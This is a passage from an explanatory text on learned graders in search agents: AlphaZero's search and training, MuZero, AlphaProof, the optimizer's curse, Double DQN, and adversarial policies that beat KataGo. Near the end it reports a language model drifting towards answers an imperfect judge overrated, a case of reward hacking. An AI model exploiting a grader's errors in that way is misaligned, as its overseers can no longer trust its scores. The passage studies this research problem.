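The second term is a bonus for moves to which the policy head gives a high probability and which the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as a move is visited more, so $Q$ has more influence as the search goes on. The constant $c$ scales the bonus.

Suppose there are three legal moves, $c$ is 1.5, and the search has run nine simulations. The square root of 9 is 3, so the bonus for move A is 1.5 × 0.6 × 3/6 = 0.45.

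| Move | Prior | Visits | $Q$ | Bonus | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

The policy head gives move A a higher probability, but move B has scored better so far, so the tenth simulation explores B. The simulation then applies the same rule to the opponent's replies, counting scores from the opponent's side, and continues down the tree until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.

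The program adds this position to the tree and runs the network on it once. The policy head supplies priors for the moves from that position, and the value head supplies a score. If the game has already ended, the program takes the score from the rules instead.

Suppose the new position scores 0.5 from the point of view of the player at the root. The program uses this score to update the average value $Q$ of every move on the path. Move B, for example, had three visits with an average of 0.30, a total of 0.90. The new score brings the total to 1.40 over four visits, so $Q$ rises to 0.35.

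AlphaZero runs 800 of these simulations for each move during training. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600, which took about 0.4 seconds.

### Choosing a move by visit counts

When the search ends, the program chooses by visits and not by $Q$:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

When the temperature $\tau$ is 1, the probabilities are the visit shares, which are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 after the tenth simulation. During training, AlphaZero samples its moves from these probabilities so that its games vary. In matches, it plays the most visited move.

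If the search stopped at ten simulations, AlphaZero would therefore play A in a match, although B has the higher average. If the search continues and the next two simulations also score 0.35, both go through B, which overtakes A as the visits become 5, 6 and 1.

The value network is a used grader in the sense defined earlier, as changing its output shows. If the new position had scored −0.5 instead of 0.5, the $Q$ of move B would have dropped to 0.10. The next selection scores would be about 0.57 for A and 0.38 for B, and the search would return to A. One altered score may not change the final move, but the search uses the value network hundreds of times before each move, and consistently changing its scores in favour of one option would shift visits towards it.

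AlphaGo Zero also uses its value estimates to decide when to resign. It resigns if the value of the root and the value of the best move from it both fall below a threshold. DeepMind set this threshold so that the program could have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned.

### Why the search averages scores

Most strong chess programs before AlphaZero used *alpha-beta search*, which also scores positions at the end of a line of play. It assumes that each side picks its best option, so a position takes the score of the best continuation for the side to move. AlphaZero instead averages the scores of the continuations it has explored.

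Suppose a player can move to any of four positions that are all truly worth 0, and the value network scores them at 0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. The best-option rule gives the parent position a value of 0.3, which is entirely error, while averaging the scores gives the correct value of 0. Silver and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why a neural network, which can make odd mistakes on particular positions, works well with Monte Carlo tree search. They suggest it also explains why earlier chess programs that combined neural networks with alpha-beta search couldn't compete with programs that used faster, handcrafted evaluation functions.

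Averaging only partly protects against the network's errors, because the search simulates high-scoring moves more often. The position at 0.3 would get more visits than the one at −0.2, so the average would lean towards the overestimate until deeper positions corrected it. Averaging also doesn't correct an error that the network makes throughout a branch, which is the sort of weakness that people attacking Go programs look for.

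AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, at one minute per move and lost none. It searched about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The match doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the programs also had different evaluation functions and ran on different hardware.

### The training loop

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, and it runs the full search for both sides. For each position in a finished game, the program keeps the visit shares $\pi$ from the search and the final result $z$, which is +1, 0 or −1 for the player to move. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

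$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a) + k\|\theta\|^2$$

The squared error trains the value head to predict the result of the game. The middle term trains the policy head to predict the visit shares. The last term, with a small constant $k$, keeps the weights from growing too large.

In the example, the policy head gave moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search ended with shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The slope of the middle term with respect to each move's logit is $p(a) - \pi(a)$, so the update lowers A's logit in proportion to 0.1, raises B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. In the next similar position, the policy head favours B slightly more before any search. The search then starts from better priors and can use its simulations on harder questions.

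This makes the search a policy improvement step. It takes the policy head's probabilities and usually returns better ones, and training then pulls the policy head towards them. The program then plays more games with the new weights, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, generated 4.9 million games in about three days, and then won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

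During self-play, AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the priors at the root so that the loop doesn't settle too early on the moves it first favored. A move to which the policy head gives a very low probability can still get a few visits. If those visits score well, the search visits the move more, and the policy head learns to give it a higher probability.

AlphaZero's value head scores positions that would follow from moves the agent is only considering, whereas a PPO critic helps to judge an action after the agent has tried it. The value head's scores shape the share of search visits each move receives, and the policy head learns to imitate those shares. Every position therefore provides a separate training signal for each move the search explored, even though the game yields just one result.

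That result also makes the value head's targets fairly trustworthy. The value head learns from whether the player went on to win, not from the average score of 0.17 over the ten simulations in the example. Its own earlier errors therefore don't enter the target directly, much like those of a critic trained on complete returns. Because $z$ comes from games in which both sides searched, $v$ estimates the result between two players with search. The policy head on its own might lose from a position that the value head correctly scores as winning.

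### What the designers wrote

DeepMind's engineers gave AlphaZero's network a value head, chose the game result as its target, and wrote the search that calls the network. Reinforcement learning changed only the network's weights, $\theta$, so it could not have removed the search from the program or added it to a program that lacked it.

The engineers also supplied the rules of each game. The program needs them to work out the position after each move and the winner at the end. They encoded the board as a grid suited to the network, and they scaled the exploration noise to the usual number of legal moves. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected. Silver and colleagues list these items to show how little knowledge of Go the program was given, but the list also shows how much of the agent's structure was in place before it played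 a game.

Game-playing programs used graders in their search long before AlphaZero. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played scores positions with a weighted sum of features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, which people designed and then tuned by hand and by computer. Other chess programs use a learned function instead. KnightCap learned to predict results with a small neural network and reached the level of a human master, and Giraffe trained by self-play and performed comparably to an international master. Early Monte Carlo programs for Go evaluated positions with playouts, which are simulated games played to the end. All of these agents have a grader at run time, whether or not reinforcement learning helped produce it.

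An engineer could also use PPO to train a network with the same two heads, then delete the value head and let the policy head choose moves alone. The resulting player would have no explicit grader. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can train a useful grader for an agent, but poor evidence that training creates graders by default.

### Tree search as regularized policy optimization

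The selection formula looks arbitrary, and its designers did put it together by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found that it approximately solves a standard problem. The visit shares come close to the policy $\bar\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,y(a) \;-\; \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(p, y), \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

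over all possible policies $y$. Here $N$ is the total number of simulations and $|A|$ is the number of moves. The first term rewards putting probability on moves with high scores. The KL divergence measures how far $y$ is from the policy head's probabilities $p$, so the second term penalizes large changes. PPO's clipping has a similar purpose, since it also keeps each update close to the old policy.

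The exact solution is

$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\, p(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the three moves after nine simulations, $\lambda_N$ is 1.5 × 3/12 = 0.375 and $\alpha$ works out at 0.55. The table compares the solution with the visit shares, which Grill and colleagues compute with one extra visit for every move to avoid dividing by zero.

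| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit shares after 9 simulations | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Exact solution after 9 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Visit shares after 10 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Exact solution after 10 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

After nine simulations, A has the right share, C has too much, and B has too little. The selection rule picks B, which moves the shares towards the exact solution. Grill and colleagues prove that the rule never selects a move whose share is already above its share in that solution.

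The last two rows also illustrate a weakness they point out. The score of 0.5 immediately makes B the preferred move in the exact solution, while A still has the larger visit share. With hundreds of simulations this delay hardly matters, but with only a few it can lead to a worse move and a worse training target. They modified AlphaZero to use the exact solution and report that the modified version reliably outperformed the original on Atari games and continuous control tasks.

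The grader's influence grows with the number of simulations, because $\lambda_N$ falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. In the example with three moves, it drops from 0.375 at nine simulations to about 0.05 at 800, where the choice depends mostly on the search scores and only slightly on the policy head. Giving a trained AlphaZero more time per move therefore makes it rely more heavily on its value network, without changing its weights.

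### MuZero, which also learns the model

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out what each move leads to. For a video game or a robot, there may be no such rules to hand over. MuZero, another DeepMind program, learns a replacement for them. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, describe it with these functions:

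$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^{k-1}), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f_\theta(s^k)$$

The function $h$ turns the agent's observations so far into a hidden state, a list of numbers. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The function $f$ gives move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. The tree search also works as it does in AlphaZero, except that $g$ predicts every position below the root.

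Rewards can also arrive before the end of an episode, so the score of a new position after $k$ imagined steps is

$$r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r^k + \gamma^k v^k$$

In the maze from earlier, a well-trained MuZero agent that imagines two moves along the right-hand corridor would predict rewards of −1 and −1 and a remaining value of 9. With $\gamma = 1$, these sum to 7, which matches the score for a right turn in the agent's table. But MuZero computes this score at run time from several learned parts, one of which predicts the reward itself, so it contains a learned grader for single steps as well as one for the future as a whole.

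MuZero's dynamics function learns only from how well MuZero predicts rewards, values and search policies, so its hidden states need not contain a picture of the maze. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, describes a family of methods in which the model can be arbitrarily abstract if planning in it is equivalent to planning in the real environment. Hamrick and colleagues also tried a version that had to reconstruct its observations. Its model was slightly more accurate, but its behaviour didn't change much.

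Hamrick and colleagues train the value function on a different target from AlphaZero's. They add up the real rewards over the next few steps and use the search's estimate for the rewards after that. This is bootstrapping, and it brings back the problem that errors in the value function can enter its training data.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MuZero as tightly coupling search and training, so that search improves the training targets and training improves later searches. It says the design influenced later methods for stochastic environments, complex action spaces and learning from recorded data. More of the agent is learned than in AlphaZero, but people still wrote the search and specified where the learned parts fit into it.

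### AlphaProof and later theorem provers

Proving theorems resembles playing a game in some ways, since a proof is a sequence of steps and most sequences fail to prove the theorem. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025, *Nature*) describes AlphaProof as inspired by AlphaZero. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software can check every step. Google DeepMind (2024) had announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

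*AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by the co-author Julian Schrittwieser, explains that AlphaProof treats theorem proving as a game in which a position is an unfinished proof and a move is a *tactic*, such as starting a proof by induction. A neural network guides a tree search over tactics, much as in AlphaZero. According to the news article *DeepMind’s latest*, the network has a few billion parameters, and training rewarded it for each statement it proved or disproved and penalized it for each step.

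A tactic can split a proof into several parts that must all be proved. Induction, for example, leaves a base case and an induction step. At these splits, AlphaProof uses a special node that passes the score of the hardest part up the tree. Suppose the base case scores −2, because it seems to need two more steps, and the induction step scores −12. Averaging them would give −7, which would make the tactic look better than it is. The node instead passes on −12, the score of the part most likely to stall the proof.

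Lean gives AlphaProof a safeguard that AlphaZero lacks. If the learned guidance is wrong about an unfinished proof, the search may waste time or miss a proof, but Lean still rejects any invalid proof. In chess, AlphaZero plays its chosen move without any such check, so a mistaken score can lose the game.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes language-model agents that draft a proof sketch and edit it by search and replace. After each turn, Lean checks whether the sketch compiles, and if it doesn't, Lean's error message guides the next edit. In this part of the system, the feedback at run time comes from a coded verifier and describes what went wrong, whereas a value network only returns a number.

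### What search adds at run time

AlphaGo Zero's designers entered it in a tournament both with and without its search. Without the search, the program ran the network once per position and played the move to which the policy head gave the highest probability. Each program had five seconds per move. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

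| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The full program rates 2,130 points higher than its network does without search. Taken literally, the rating formula implies that the network would win fewer than one in 100,000 games against the full program, although nobody has measured a win rate that low. The network alone rates below all the other versions of AlphaGo in the table.

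Without search, the network still plays nearly as well as AlphaGo Fan, which ran its own search on 176 GPUs. Silver (2016) reported earlier that the first AlphaGo's networks, without look-ahead, matched the best programs that simulated thousands of random games. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who talked about AlphaGo on the Dwarkesh Podcast, finds it mysterious that a network of about ten layers can "amortize" such a deep search. Training on visit shares must have put much of what the search finds into the policy head's weights.

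We can't tell from these ratings how much of the gap is due to the value head. The bare network plays without the search or the value head, and the tournament had no player with just one of them. Another experiment in the same paper gives some indirect evidence. When Silver and colleagues merged separate policy and value networks into one with two heads, the network became slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting results, and the program gained around 600 Elo points with the same search. Better value estimates probably account for some of this gain, but so does the computation saved by merging the networks.

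The merged network also has a shared trunk, so even without search it may still contain an estimate of who is winning. Later experiments on chess networks have examined whether such networks also look ahead internally.

Hamrick and colleagues made a more detailed comparison using MuZero, which they trained on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the puzzle game Sokoban and 9×9 Go. They switched the search on and off for three purposes: producing the policy head's training targets, choosing actions during training (and so determining what data the agent sees), and choosing actions after training. The table gives the median score across tasks, with an untrained policy at 0% and the full MuZero at 100%.

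| What the full search does | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one step of look-ahead for the targets) | 46.7% |
| Produces training targets | 68.5% |
| Chooses actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both during training | 90.3% |
| Both during training, and chooses actions afterwards | 100% |

In every row but the last, the trained agent acts from its policy head alone. Using search throughout training raises the median from 46.7% to 90.3%, and keeping it at run time adds less than 10 points. So on most of these tasks, an engineer could train the agent with the value function and search, then delete both with little loss in performance. Search at run time made a large difference in two exceptions, 9×9 Go and Acrobot, in which the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum.

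This fits the result from AlphaGo Zero. Both papers find that run-time search matters in Go, where the best move can depend on a long exchange that a single pass through the network may miss. The effect sizes are hard to compare because one paper reports tournament ratings and the other reports rewards scaled to MuZero's results. Hamrick and colleagues also suspect that many popular test environments require little planning. In training, a tree only two steps deep gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

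More search was not always better. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents 625 simulations per move, the median score fell 4.7 points below that of the normal search. This test did not include Go. The researchers also replaced the learned dynamics with a perfect simulator, because learned dynamics can drift from the real environment over many imagined steps. This typically raised scores by only about 2 points, but the score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, partly because the simulator revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

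A similar test used new mazes in a small version of Pacman, with agents that had trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes. With the learned model, search improved results slightly up to 125 simulations, and beyond that made them much worse. Agents did better with the perfect simulator, but still fell far short of what direct training on the new mazes would have achieved. A correct forecast of the next position is of limited use if the value function and policy have not learned to handle the new maze, because the agent still can't tell how good that position is.

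One test replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which expands every move at one level before going deeper, regardless of the policy head's output. Sokoban has five possible actions, so after five simulations the agent has scored them all and takes the one with the highest value, much like the agent with the table from the maze. Even with the perfect simulator, the Sokoban agent did much worse than the policy head alone, so the errors came from the value function.

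Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to the value function's training data, which came from games in which the agent mostly chose sensible actions. Its scores for positions after unusual actions can therefore be badly wrong. Monte Carlo tree search rarely evaluates those positions, because the priors assign few simulations to unusual actions. Breadth-first search scores the unusual actions along with the rest, so one large overestimate is enough to make the agent choose a bad move.

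## What happens when an agent maximizes a mistaken grader

Any agent that picks the option its grader scores highest has some version of the Sokoban agent's problem with overestimates, even if the grader is right on average.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an agent has $n$ options with true values $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$. Its grader gives option $i$ the score $V_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the error $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero. The agent takes the option with the highest score, $i^*$. If $j$ is the option that is truly best, then

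$$\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[V_j] = \mu_j \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*}]$$

The first inequality holds because the winner's score is at least as high as $j$'s, and the last holds because no option is worth more than the best one. So the winner's average score is at least as high as its average true value, and it is strictly higher if errors ever put another option ahead of $j$. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

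The size of the effect depends on how many options the agent compares. In the table, every option is truly worth 0 and every score has a standard normal error, so a score is typically off by about 1 in either direction.

| Number of options | Expected score of the winner | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |

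The growth is slow. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit of $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ for $n$ options, which is 3.7 for 1,000 options. But this limit assumes that the errors are normally distributed, so very large ones almost never occur. If a grader is usually accurate but occasionally wrong by a huge amount, the winner's score can rise much faster as the search gets longer.

The agent in the table loses nothing by its choice, because all the options are equally good, but it overestimates the value of the option it picks. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the bias in the chosen option's estimated value from the regret of not picking the best option, and shows that the best correction depends on which problem the decision-maker cares about.

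The bias shrinks as the options move apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options with standard normal errors. When the true values are equal, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 on average. With a gap of 1 between neighbouring values, the overestimate is 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. With a gap of 3, these figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The original paper put the overestimate at a gap of 1 at only 0.22, because of an error in the simulation.)

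### The Bayesian correction and what it assumes

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to correct the scores before comparing them. The decision-maker starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how good options of this kind tend to be, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with each score. If the true values are normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the error on option $i$ is normal with standard deviation $s_i$, the corrected estimate is

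$$\hat\mu_i = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_i^2}\,(V_i - m)$$

The formula barely changes a precise score but moves a noisy one most of the way back to $m$. *SAGE* (2026), which optimizes prompts by trial, uses this formula to adjust the measured gains of winning prompts. If all the scores are equally noisy, they move toward $m$ by the same proportion, so the same option wins with a more realistic estimate. The correction can change the choice only when some scores are noisier than others.

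A commenter on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Anyone who picks the box marked 60 gets five fewer coins than the first box holds.

The dice errors have a standard deviation of about 8.2. With a prior centred on 45 and $\tau = 5$, the shrinkage factor is 0.27. The corrected estimate for the box marked 60 is then about 49, so the method correctly picks the first box. With $\tau = 10$, the factor is 0.60 and the estimate is 54, so the method still picks the wrong box. The method needs a reasonable prior and a reasonable estimate of how noisy each score is. Another commenter on the post objects that it isn't obvious which prior to use.

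A value network like AlphaZero's provides neither of these. It outputs one number for a position, with no indication of how wrong that number might be.

### Overestimation in Q-learning

Q-learning is subject to the optimizer's curse during training, because its target for each score includes a maximum over other scores: $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. Suppose the next state has ten actions that are all worth 0, and their scores have independent standard normal errors. The target is then too high by about $1.5\gamma$ on average. The algorithm moves the previous action's score towards this target, and that score is then used in the targets for earlier states, so the overestimate spreads backwards.

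The errors don't have to be random for this to happen. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, consider a state where all $m$ actions have the same true value and the errors in their scores add up to zero. If the average squared error is $C$, the highest score is too high by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

With four actions and $C = 1$, that is at least 0.58, whether the errors come from noise, too little data or a network that can't fit the true function.

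In DQN, the same weights choose the best next action and supply its value, so one mistake can do both. Van Hasselt and colleagues separate the two jobs in an algorithm called Double DQN:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a} Q(s',a;\theta);\ \theta^-\big)$$

The current weights $\theta$ choose the action, and $\theta^-$, an older copy of the weights that DQN already keeps, supplies the value. If the current network overrates an action and the older copy doesn't, the target isn't inflated. The two sets of weights still share many errors, because the algorithm refreshes the copy every 10,000 steps. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) accordingly describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy.

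Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated its returns in all 49 Atari games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's game scores fell as its value estimates climbed. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, Double DQN, using settings tuned for DQN, raised the median result from 93.5% to 114.7%. In Asterix, the average score rose from about 6,000 to 15,000.

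Scores fell in some games, though, including by half in Centipede. DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns. A DQN agent's choices depend only on how it ranks actions, so the harm comes from errors that differ between actions.

Double DQN changes only the training target. The finished agent still takes the action its network scores highest, and that score is still more likely than the others to be too high.

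### Training an adversary to beat KataGo

Atari agents run into their graders' errors by accident, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) deliberately looked for errors in a much stronger program, KataGo, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play and searches with a policy head and a value head, much as AlphaZero does.

The researchers trained a second program, the *adversary*, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the *victim*. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves in games against the victim. It also used tree search, modified so that at positions where the victim was to move, the search ran the victim's network and sampled a move from its policy head. The adversary therefore needed to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the weights and could not compute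 gradients through them. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions, then to versions with more search.

The first of the two attacks gets KataGo to pass too soon. The adversary leaves a few stones scattered inside KataGo's territory. Human players would normally treat these stones as dead, but under the computer rules KataGo was trained on, they cancel the points for that area. When KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, which ends the game with the adversary ahead. This attack took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search.

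A little search makes the attack less effective. When KataGo ran just eight simulations per move (eight *visits*), the adversary's win rate dropped to 15%, although it was 88% when the adversary simulated KataGo's search in full. Search probably helps because two passes end the game, so the finished position is only two moves away and the rules give its exact score. This adversary lost all 1,000 games after the researchers patched KataGo to stop it from passing while the result could still change.

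They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it found a different weakness. In this *cyclic attack*, the adversary leads KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The table gives results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the patch.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
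|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary won most of the 50 games in the last row, though with so few games the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from roughly 58% to 84%.

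The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo's value network misevaluates these rings. In a typical game that KataGo lost, its predicted chance of winning was above 99% for most of the game and often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

This also explains why so much search didn't fix the problem. The positions in this part of the tree all contain the same ring, so the network's errors are mostly in the same direction and averaging doesn't cancel them. More search does help, as the falling win rates show, because it can reach positions closer to the capture.

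Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary beat two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, in 6.1% and 3.5% of games. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

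### One or two meaningless stones

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for errors in single positions instead of whole games. They took positions from recorded games, added one or two stones that should make no difference, and checked whether the program then played an obviously bad move.

A stone counted as meaningless if adding it changed the chance of winning no more than a pass would. An "examiner", a strong program that ran 800 simulations, measured this. Because the examiner can make the same mistake as the program under test, it received the best move from the original position as a hint.

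With two added stones, the attack succeeded on over 90% of positions against networks without search, and on at least 58% against programs with 50 simulations per move. Amateur players who checked the examples agreed that the move was obviously inferior in 90% of them. In one example, KataGo stops trying to capture a large group and saves four of its own stones instead. After 50 simulations, the search still hasn't found the capture, because the policy head gives that move too low a prior. So some of these failures come from the actor's proposals as much as from the grader.

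Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic, since the move history implies that KataGo chose to play a pointless stone. An attacker who could force its opponent's moves would have easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues criticize the pass attack in turn, because it wins only under a scoring rule that people rarely use without first removing the dead stones. The cyclic attack avoids both objections, because the adversary plays only legal moves and captures KataGo's stones on the board.

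### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after it was trained further, it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated training for nine rounds: the victim trained against the latest adversary, then a new adversary trained against the victim. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

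| Defence | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions (December 2023 network) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Seeded positions (December 2023 network) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Seeded positions (May 2024 network) | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
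| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack is new, but it weakens as KataGo searches more. The other attacks in the table are variations on the ring, and the differences between them hardly matter to a human defender.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row levelled off at a win rate of about 4% when the victim had 4,096 visits. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the adversary in the second row won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. In the arms race, training adversaries to find new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training victims to defend against known ones.

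The transformer result is the most informative about the cause, because KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional network might be responsible. Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to learn how rings are captured. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a convolutional-transformer hybrid against the cyclic adversary, and Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

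KataGo is still stronger than the best humans in ordinary play. In July 2026, the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). He chose the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (quoted in Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). A value network can therefore be accurate enough to outplay a champion and still misjudge positions an amateur would get right.

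### The attacker is outside the agent

The adversary's training rewards it for winning, so it sets up positions that KataGo's value network overrates. KataGo does not seek out these positions, but it plays into them because the moves that lead there have high scores, much as the maze agent might walk up to a painted exit by mistake.

The Go results support one premise of Turner's argument against grader-optimization. Even a grader with superhuman average accuracy can have large errors, and a program that optimizes against the grader can find them with a fraction of the compute used to train the grader. The results don't show that an agent with such a grader will want to find the grader's errors. Testing that would require an agent that also knows the score is wrong, like the maze agent that is told about the painting.

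KataGo's own search selects for overestimates to some extent, because it compares thousands of scores and favours the high ones. This does little visible damage in ordinary games, partly because of how board games work.

### What limits the curse in board games

The rules of Go are exact, so every position in the search tree could really occur, and any line that reaches the end of the game gets its true score. If a move ranks first only because the network overrates it, the search will usually examine it more closely than its rivals, and the deeper positions may reveal the mistake.

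Training then corrects errors that survive the search. Suppose the value head scores a certain kind of position at 0.5, but its true value is −0.2. The agent will steer towards such positions because of their high score, and it will lose more of those games than it wins. The value head trains on the real results, so its score falls towards −0.2. By picking overrated moves, the agent produces the data needed to correct their scores. Training corrects underrated moves less reliably, because the agent may rarely try them.

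This correction only applies to positions that come up in the agent's own games. If neither side in self-play can attack a ring effectively, few results will contradict the value head's scores. That would explain why the error persisted through more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, and why adding known cyclic positions to the training protected against the known attack but not its variants.

Open-ended tasks lack much of this protection. An agent that plans a company's hiring for the next year has no exact rules for what each decision leads to. It can't carry out the plan a million times and learn from the results, and no program can score the outcome the way it can score a finished game of Go. Some tasks fall in between. A proof in Lean can be checked exactly once it's finished, and software can be tested, although tests can miss bugs.

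The lack of a real result matters most for training, because if another learned model judges the outcome, its mistakes enter the training signal and more practice can reinforce an error instead of removing it. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on programming problems with another language model as the judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the judge's scores kept rising while the reward from running the tests peaked early, then fell. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final reward was 0.869, close to the 0.884 from training on the tests. Each result comes from a single run.

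*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that verifiers did no measurable harm when their scores were too high or too low overall but ranked answers almost correctly, for much the same reason that a uniform overestimate doesn't hurt a DQN agent. Errors in the ranking are more dangerous. In the run with the small judge, ordinary training was enough to move the model towards answers that the judge overrated, without anyone training an adversary to find them.

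## Reward models and verifiers in language-model systems

The judge in that experiment was a finished model before the run began, as is typical in language-model training. Engineers fit a model to people's preferences, write a program that checks answers, or use another language model to score them. Reinforcement learning then trains the actor on the scores.

### From pairs of answers to a score

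To make a reward model for written answers, engineers ask people to choose between two answers to the same prompt, then adjust the reward model's weights until the preferred answers tend to get higher scores. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

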